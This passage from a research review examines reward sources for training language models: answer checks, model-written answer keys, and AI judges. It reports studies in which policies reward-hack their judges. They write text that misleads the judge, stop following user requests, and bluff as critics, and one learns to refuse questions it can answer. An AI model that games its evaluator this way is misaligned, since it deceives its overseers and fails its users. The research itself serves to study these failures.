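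The two counts therefore matter for different goals. Someone training a model to write proofs would not want half of the accepted olympiad solutions in the training set. If the goal is to get physics answers right, a repaired mistake is arguably harmless and may even be a useful example of self-correction.

Neither study compared the models with their versions before training, so neither measured what the rewards had changed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does make this comparison. With GPT-4o as the annotator, it reports derivation and arithmetic errors in a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on final-answer rewards. But the untrained model also made derivation errors, so the reward may not have caused them.

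### Why answer rewards can still favour sound reasoning

A training set can contain many unsound solutions and still improve the model's reasoning, as long as it contains fewer of them than the model's ordinary output. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. Let s be the share of sound solutions among the samples for a prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the average advantages are

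$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α exceeds β, training makes sound solutions more likely on average and unsound ones less likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. In the four-option example, the advantages are about +0.90 for sound solutions and −0.60 for unsound ones.

Filtering has the same tendency. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives that the best possible result of fine-tuning on right-answer samples is a model that reasons as the old one did when it got the answer right. In the example, this multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by α/β, which is 4. If the model reproduces its training data perfectly and guesses are right as often as before, the share of sound reasoning rises from 40 to 73 percent after one round and 91 percent after two. With two options,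 it rises more slowly, to 57 and then 73 percent.

To test the idea, Wen and colleagues replaced pass@k with a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but on the stricter score the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The effect was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

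An 8-billion-parameter language model graded the reasoning in these experiments, and Wen and colleagues checked only some of its verdicts by hand. They had it grade each solution several times, which reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove consistent ones. For example, if the grader favored the orderly style of a trained model, that bias could produce part of the measured gap.

Their training run also shows that the improvement can be slow. After 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easier training questions was right, yet a substantial share of the solutions still had flawed reasoning. This is likely because GRPO gets no training signal from a question once all its sampled answers are right, so training no longer makes the remaining unsound solutions less likely. The theorem describes the direction of training only while some answers are still wrong.

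Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, because a bias from pretraining can happen to produce the right answer. But they define sound reasoning as both accurate and complete, so it should nearly always end in the true answer. For β to be much higher than α, the answer key would usually have to be wrong. A more common problem is probably a shortcut that works almost every time, which brings β close to α, so the reward hardly favours sound reasoning over the shortcut.

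### More samples, and a check on the arithmetic

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, studied rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws many solutions per question. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question and discarded those with a wrong final answer or an equation whose stated result didn't match Python's calculation. The Python check verifies part of the reasoning externally, but it can't detect an equation that is calculated correctly but wrong for the problem.

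Yuan and colleagues kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. Their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about 5 were distinct. Ordinary fine-tuning on human solutions gave this model a test accuracy of 35.9 percent, and training on the distinct solutions raised it to 41.7 percent. The 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions, about 89 per question, but fewer than 3 distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve. Additional correct solutions help little if they all repeat the same reasoning. Pooling the solutions of several models raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3 percent, but this meant training it partly on other models' solutions.

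Singh and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling and training in a method they call ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, the first step samples solutions and keeps those that pass the check, and the second trains the base model on them. For each problem in MATH, a competition benchmark, they sampled 32 solutions and kept at most 10, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set.

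With Google's PaLM 2 models, this raised MATH accuracy by about 6 points. Three rounds gave 41.9 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for one round with three times as many samples, probably because a better model finds solutions that the original one misses. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. There were only 2,342 training problems, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which can happen even when the reward is accurate.

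Confirming a difference of a few points between such methods takes repeated runs. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) applied the same rejection-sampling recipe with two random seeds and got 60.1 percent on its easy and medium problems with one seed and 55.7 percent with the other.

### What to do with the wrong answers

All of these methods discard failed attempts, which make up most of the samples on hard problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) finds that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers become more varied as problems get harder, with a correlation of 0.55 between error rate and variety. The discarded attempts thus contain many different mistakes, which a model could perhaps learn to recognise.

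*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the wrong solutions to train a second model, a verifier. The generator still learns only from solutions with the right answer. The verifier learns from pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. At test time, the generator writes many candidates and the verifier picks one. This improved accuracy by 4 to 17 points over earlier methods on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Some of these comparisons set the best of 64 candidates against a single answer, so extra computing at test time explains part of the improvement. But V-STaR also beat majority voting and an older type of verifier, which also choose among several candidates.

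V-STaR labels the verifier's training solutions with the same answer keys and tests it uses for the generator's. An unsound solution that reaches the right answer therefore counts as a preferred example for both models. V-STaR makes fuller use of the answer checks but adds no new information about the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can use failures more directly, by making them less likely, but this helps less than one might expect. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with a method that trains only on fresh samples with right answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO averaged 56.3 percent over three mathematics benchmarks, and the right-answers-only method averaged 56.1 percent. The right-answers-only method learned faster at first, but its outputs soon became less varied, and GRPO then overtook it.

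A simpler algorithm, with a reward of −1 for every wrong answer, did worse than training on right answers alone. Prompts where every sample was wrong were especially harmful. GRPO skips these prompts, which seems less wasteful given this result. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the final answer may be too coarse a label for failures, because training lowers the probability of a whole solution even when nine steps are good and only one is wrong. Labelling solutions by their final answer therefore accepts some bad steps and rejects some good ones.

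### Confidence after training only on successes

A model trained only on solutions with right answers never sees a wrong solution labelled as wrong, so it might become overconfident. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models whether their own answers were correct and using the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Its main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right, so zero is a perfect score.

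STaR's effect on calibration was mixed on MATH, although the paper presents the loss of calibration as a consistent drawback. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, calibration error rose from 0.093 to 0.273 while accuracy improved from 40.7 to 43.2 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the error fell slightly, from 0.196 to 0.179, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it hardly changed. Even on the 4-billion-parameter model, right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones more often after STaR, though the overall level of confidence was wrong.

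To address this, Yeom and colleagues keep the failures and train the model to answer "no" when asked whether they are correct. This reduced calibration error to 0.137 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.131 on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, however, the error was higher than with STaR (0.297 compared with 0.124). Discarding failures can therefore damage calibration, but the effect depends on the model.

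### When a model wrote the answer key

The answer key supplies outside facts, but even published keys contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. A key can also be unreliable when a question has more than one defensible answer. The key for one question on metal fatigue assumed a limit of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice, so sound solutions that used the lower figure did not match the key.

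If a language model wrote the key, checking answers against it may seem no better than generator echo. Whether it is depends on two numbers: the share k of questions where the key is right, and the chance m that a wrong response, on a question where the key is wrong, ends in the same wrong answer. If the key's errors fall on questions of average difficulty, then

$$\text{TPR} = k, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-k)\,m$$

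Suppose an answer key is right on 84 percent of questions and a policy is right on 40 percent of its samples. If the key's author and the policy rarely make the same mistake, with m at 5 percent, about 99 percent of the kept answers are right. Most errors in the key then only remove a question from the training data, because no response matches the wrong answer. If the two models make mostly the same mistakes, with m at 60 percent, the share of kept answers that are right falls to 85 percent. Key errors that cluster on hard questions do more harm, because the policy gives more wrong answers there that could match the key.

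If the policy writes the key itself, with one sample per question, k is only 40 percent. With m at 60 percent, the TPR is 0.40 and the FPR is 0.36, so Youden's index is 0.04. The filter is almost useless, since 43 percent of the kept answers are right, compared with 40 percent before filtering. If the policy's wrong answers were instead spread over many different answers, agreement between two samples would be informative. Majority voting relies on this when no key exists.

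A key written by another model can therefore still supply information from outside the policy. That model may be more capable than the policy, or it may have looked the answer up or run a program to compute it. Running a program verifies the calculation but not the model's interpretation of the question. A key that stays fixed during training also can't drift with the policy, unlike one that the current policy rewrites each round. A person can check a random sample of the key beforehand to estimate k, then estimate m from how often the policy repeats the errors found.

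These averages don't show what happens on questions where the key is wrong. On those questions, a true answer never earns the reward and the key's mistake always does, so Youden's index is −m, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the mistake whenever it appears among the samples. Rationalization is especially risky here because the hint gives the model the wrong answer to argue for, so nearly every error in the key can become a training example. Without the hint, a wrong answer enters the training set only if the policy reaches it unaided. A test set with a key by the same author would not reveal the damage, since that key would probably contain many of the same mistakes.

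## AI judges as the source of reward

An answer key only works for tasks with a short answer to compare against. Summaries, advice and replies to harmful requests have no such answer. For these tasks, developers have long paid people to compare responses and trained models on their choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the responses instead.

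### From a comparison to a reward

The standard pipeline has four steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt, usually from the policy before reinforcement learning begins.
2. Show both to the judge, with instructions, and ask which is better. The judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" give a graded preference, such as 0.6 to 0.4.
3. Train a reward model, a network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores until the formula $P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = 1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))})$ reproduces the judge's preferences as closely as possible.
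4. Run reinforcement learning with $r$ as the reward.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic pioneered the method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant that still engaged with difficult requests, without using human labels of harm. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. It repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own responses, each time using a principle picked at random from a short list called the constitution. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. In the RLAIF stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of responses, a language model picked the better one according to a principle, and a reward model learned from those picks. Human raters still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the reward drew on both human and AI judgements.

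Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison slightly favours this assistant, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The constitution had about ten principles, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels. Ten principles are too few to decide many individual cases, so most of the detail in the verdicts must have come from what the judge had already learned about harm.

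Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human feedback directly. Their policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and their judge the largest. The judge saw each pair twice, in both orders, because the order can sway its choice. They also tried leaving out the reward model. In this direct version the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the reward is the probability-weighted average $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies, with these results:

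| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the policy's size, preferred to the starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct ratings from a judge of that size, preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

In a third task, evaluators rated 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

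The 66 percent in the bottom row is the most interesting result because the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (saved set of parameters), so the judge had no facts that the policy lacked. Presumably, the policy improved because the model was better at recognising good replies than at writing them. The result is not evidence about a model that judges itself over several rounds.

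Training with a weak judge also worked surprisingly well on summaries. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human raters on 62.7 percent of pairs and the largest on 78 percent. For a forced choice between two responses, the equivalent of Youden's index is twice the agreement minus 1, which gives 0.25 and 0.56. The policies trained with these judges beat the starting model 68 and 71 percent of the time, a difference within the noise. Rad and colleagues' theory would predict this for a weak signal that is better than chance. Some of both gains may be due to length, since RLAIF and RLHF both made responses longer, but both methods still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

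### A stronger judge, or just a stronger model?

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that many published gains from AI feedback may only have made up for initial fine-tuning on a weaker model's responses. In popular open recipes, GPT-3.5 had written those responses, while the stronger GPT-4 gave the feedback.

One study used the same set of prompts to train several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The models were first fine-tuned on a teacher's responses to 10 percent of the prompts, then trained on a judge's feedback for the rest. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, the feedback stage could raise the win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone matched or beat the whole pipeline for every base model.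 When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results with Anthropic's Claude followed the same pattern. The conditions favoured AI feedback, because the model that gave the feedback also scored the test.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a toy problem of 100 possible responses, where the teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's samples can only reinforce the best of them, so imitating the teacher works better.

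This doesn't contradict the same-checkpoint result, which involved no stronger model. Sharma and colleagues compared using a stronger model to write training responses with using it to judge them. For instruction-following in 2024, writing was usually the better use. Their feedback stage trained on a fixed set of pairs, so their result is weaker evidence about methods that score fresh samples throughout training. The comparison also doesn't apply to a laboratory training its most capable model, which has no stronger model to copy.

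*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and Yale, describes human or AI feedback as still the main method where nobody can check the output directly. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that RLAIF could become a dominant method for tasks without known answers, and that judging each new model with its predecessor would be a natural way to develop AI. Both papers report experiments rather than how a released model was trained, and both are mostly about how the method fails.

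### What a judge can know that the writer did not

"AI judge" covers a wide range of rewards, from something close to generator echo to something close to external verification. It depends on what the judge has to work with:

| The judge has | What this adds | What is left to the judge's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | Nothing from outside | Everything |
| More thinking time | Better use of what the judge knows | Everything |
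| Greater capability | Facts and skills the policy may lack | Everything, but the opinion is better informed |
| A rubric written by a person | What to look for and how much it counts | Whether the response meets each criterion |
| Tools, such as a search engine or code | The result of a search or calculation | What to look up or run, and what the result means |
| A reference answer | The answer | Whether two answers mean the same |

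An AI judge given the reference answer 408 can mark a response ending in "the product is four hundred and eight" as correct without being able to multiply, because it only has to check that the two match. Rating a legal essay unaided requires knowledge of the law, which the judge must use to identify omitted arguments and decide how much each omission matters. If the judge's knowledge has the same gaps as the writer's, it will miss the resulting omissions.

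Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how much a reference answer helps models judge responses by having them judge with and without it. They collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong response, labelled by human annotators. Because half the responses are right, J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Without | J with reference | Without |
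|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.1% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% | −0.12 | −0.11 |

A 4-billion-parameter judge that sees the reference answer easily beats a judge eight times its size that doesn't. The smallest judge does no better with the reference, so even comparing an answer with a reference takes some ability. Simple rules aren't enough either, since a widely used rule-based checker judged only 67 percent of the same cases correctly and was close to guessing when the answer was a phrase.

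A reference doesn't settle the hard cases. Yan and colleagues also gathered 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judges reached 87.9 percent here, but Qwen3-32B managed only 71.8. Since 70.9 percent of these responses are wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have done almost as well. (Qwen3-32B was one of the five whose disagreements defined the set, which counts against it.)

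For essays, there is less evidence, and it shows weaker agreement between AI judges and human graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compares an AI judge with three human graders on 15 model-written solutions. The scores correlate at 0.64, and agreement on pass or fail is 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge passed a test for replacing a human expert when grading human-written solutions, but not when grading model-written ones, which are the kind it would see in training. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that AI grades for written work in a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from human grades.

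Thinking longer and using a rubric can both improve a judge. Liu and colleagues measured judges' agreement with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, which thought for about 40, 200 and 980 tokens before giving a score and reached agreement of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89 respectively. Giving an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, raised its agreement from 0.42 to 0.61. A rubric also helps when the judge writes it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that judges apply different criteria to different answers to the same question, and that writing out the criteria first substantially reduces this inconsistency, although it gives the judge no new facts.

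### Agreement with people and correctness

Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with human preferences on 78 percent of pairs, which is about as high as is useful, because human raters agree with one another on only 73 to 77 percent of those pairs. But agreement measures how well the judge predicts what people like, and people like some false statements, so a judge that copied human preferences perfectly would also copy the raters' oversights. When Lee and colleagues read summaries from both kinds of policy, they noticed that the one trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, though a small blind comparison found no significant difference in accuracy.

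A judge can have high overall accuracy on objective questions and still do poorly on the cases that need a judge most. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds that judges were right about 96 to 97 percent of the time on an accuracy-classification task but only 60 to 70 percent on its ambiguous cases. With the basic prompt, 359 of the 406 errors were on ambiguous cases, and 83 percent of those were too lenient. Reinforcement learning probably makes this worse, because a policy makes fewer obvious mistakes as it improves, so more of the mistakes left for the judge to catch are difficult ones.

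The wording of the question also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests judges on explanations of why an automated system denied a request. An explanation is valid if changing the facts it names would reverse the decision, which an exact check determines. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three recent judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, was 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance level.

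A judge could fairly rate an explanation as correct because its reason was true, even if that reason was not enough to reverse the decision. But the ratings did little better at tracking whether explanations were faithful to the system. When the same prompt asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two stronger judges could evidently distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones, but asking them "is this correct?" was a poor way to get that judgement.

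Judges also respond to how an answer is presented. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests 14 judges that handle both images and text. On average, they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was attached, and explanations meant to persuade worked no better than plain ones. Among wrong answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect, 36 to 39 percent passed when an explanation was added, compared with 10 percent when filler text was added. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead became stricter. This matters for training because a policy that reasons in writing attaches a plausible explanation to nearly every answer.

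Response order affects better judges less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping two responses changed a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's verdict 32 percent of the time and the strongest judges' verdicts 12 to 15 percent of the time. Showing the judge both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of this bias. Bias toward longer answers is harder to correct because longer answers are often better.

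Two papers found little evidence that judges favour their own writing. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, leaving out each judge's own explanations changed each AUROC by at most 0.005. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had a reference answer, and models could correctly judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Neither result covers a judge choosing between its own essay and another model's without a reference, where the judgement depends more on taste. Leaving out a judge's own texts also does not correct for mistakes it shares with other models.

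### What training does to the signal

All these measurements use responses that nobody had optimised against the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked judges while policies trained against them. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K word problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. The reward was the probability a frozen judge assigned to the final answer being correct, without a reference answer or any reasoning beforehand. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge.

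The table shows the seven with the smaller policy, which started at 33 percent accuracy on held-out problems. For each judge, Wang chose a threshold that accepted 80 percent of right answers before training, then tracked the share of wrong answers above it.

| Judge | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start | Steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
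| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

At that threshold, the best judge's J fell from 0.64 at the start to at most 0.53 by steps 101 to 150, even assuming it then accepted every right answer. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, J fell from 0.37 to at most 0.01. The judges' parameters stayed fixed, while the policy's wrong answers shifted towards what each judge already tended to accept.

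No combination gained more than about 4 points of held-out accuracy at any time, and most had lost accuracy by the end. To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so for that policy only the drops in accuracy are evidence against the judges.

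The accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B judge scored this answer 0.82, though nothing in it looks like an attempt to deceive.

Kenton and colleagues saw the same decline with much larger models. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy trained on competition-style mathematics with a smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on each solution. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the notation used for J,

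$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

so it always has the same sign as J. It fell steadily as training went on. Accuracy rose to 72.6 percent and then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy came to rely on text aimed at influencing the judge, and the judge's own reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had an answer key for evaluation. A developer who needs an AI judge has no answer key, and so sees only the rising reward.

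### The judge, or the gap between judge and policy?

Kenton and colleagues write that the problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. If this gap in capability determines how quickly the judge fails, even a good judge will fail once policies overtake it, but if the judge's own quality does, improving the judge helps whatever the policy. In one experiment they weakened the judge, and it failed sooner. That result can't decide between the two explanations, because weakening the judge both lowers its quality and changes the gap.

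Wang's design separates them by pairing different judges with different policies. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge has over the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If the size of this advantage determined how quickly a judge began to accept wrong answers, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter judge to accept half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. Instead, it reached that point 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison of judge-policy pairs gave the same result.

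Across all 12 combinations, the eventual depth of the failure correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial AUROC and at only −0.30 with the gap. How soon the failure began did not correlate significantly with either, and the data can't statistically separate the two explanations for either outcome. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of initially rejected wrong answers that later passed was 37 percent for Qwen, 67 percent for Llama and 85 percent for OLMo, so knowing a judge's size does not replace testing it.

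So the evidence better supports judge quality, but only for judges at least as capable as the policy. Only one combination had a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The design therefore barely tests Kenton and colleagues' case, in which the policy becomes more capable than its judge. Wang's judges also answered without thinking, and a thinking judge may behave differently.

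### Would a judge that thinks hold up better?

Liu and colleagues tested this on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, whose scores they treated as correct. It scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce the scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning, which they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

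Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum reward from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising.

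The outputs that Liu and colleagues read suggest that having the judge reason doesn't solve the problem. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. By then, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge into giving a high score. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The same pattern also misled a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark scored by GPT-4.1, this policy got 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern didn't stop it.

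The gold scores therefore can't serve as evidence of quality in these runs. The reasoning judges resisted the cruder exploits that worked on the other judges, but the gold judge also missed the exploit that remained, so the method would have looked successful to anyone checking only the gold score.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge, measured before training, was a poor predictor of how well the policies trained on its rewards would do. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had an agreement of 0.88, but its policies failed. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an agreement of 0.86, and its policies reached high gold scores. Another reasoning judge of the same size, trained without the gold judge's reasoning, had an agreement of 0.85, and its policies failed like those of the non-reasoning judges.

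### Rubrics, retraining and an opponent

Rubrics helped less in training than their effect on agreement suggested. With rubrics from the gold judge, the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but the policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking in the same way. A person's rubric might name things that a model, which wrote these rubrics, wouldn't think of. The judge would still have to decide whether the response meets them, though, and a policy could still exploit that decision.

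Retraining the judge addresses a different weakness, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model learns from the early policy's responses and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. One remedy is to train a new reward model periodically on fresh responses. Lee and colleagues avoided this extra training by taking ratings directly from the judge, and human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same judge's choices. But the judges in Wang's and in Kenton and colleagues' experiments also scored responses directly and still failed, so staleness can only be part of the problem.

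A developer can also train the judge on the outputs that fooled it. Wang cites an experiment in which a judge hardened against known manipulations no longer gave sudden bursts of false rewards during training. It is less clear whether this works against fluent solutions with a wrong sum, because to catch those the judge must get better at arithmetic, not just recognise a pattern. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also gives reason for caution, since the gains of its fine-tuned verifier didn't carry over to long training.

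Kenton and colleagues respond by adding a critic that opposes the policy. One copy of the model solves the problem, and another writes a critique for the judge. If the solver earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r, so the critic is rewarded for finding real errors. With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with a true answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak.

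The method needed careful balancing. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge scored as if it were substance. The limit prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics bluffed and misrepresented the solution, but adding a round in which the solver could reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. These results are all from mathematics, where a critic can point to a particular false step, and Kenton and colleagues leave open whether they carry over to tasks without clear answers. Simply showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than the ordinary setup.

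### Which of a judge's mistakes carry over to new questions

A policy can learn a judge's mistake on one question without repeating it on others. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs (*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Unlike Wang, they used a KL penalty.

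One artificial grader rewarded a fixed but arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers. After the policy trained with it, the grader rewarded 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new ones. The policy had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded on each training question. Correct knowledge carried over just as poorly, since training with an answer key, or with the far stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one additional answer per hundred new questions. The policy has no grader when it answers a new question, so it can only use what it learned about its own confidence and about kinds of questions.

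The judge's mistakes about one kind of question did carry over to other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98 percent of the 187 former-state capitals that it had known and that weren't in the training set, but it kept answering questions about present-day states. It still knew most of the capitals it refused to give, since it got 94 percent of them right when "I don't know" was blocked.

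To show that the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the refusal rate rose from 5 percent when all 12 were accepted to 90 percent when all were rejected. This is a clear example of a shared error. The judge had rejected answers that it rated as probably correct. It gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a 96 percent chance of being correct, but the cut-off was 98 percent. Yue and Vance had set it that high because at the default cut-off the judge accepted too many wrong answers and the policy never learned to abstain. Neither average accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" showed that the policy had largely stopped answering questions in this category.

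The judge's preference for a form of answer also carried over to the trained model, and this sometimes helped. With an OLMo judge, the Llama model began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong became correct.

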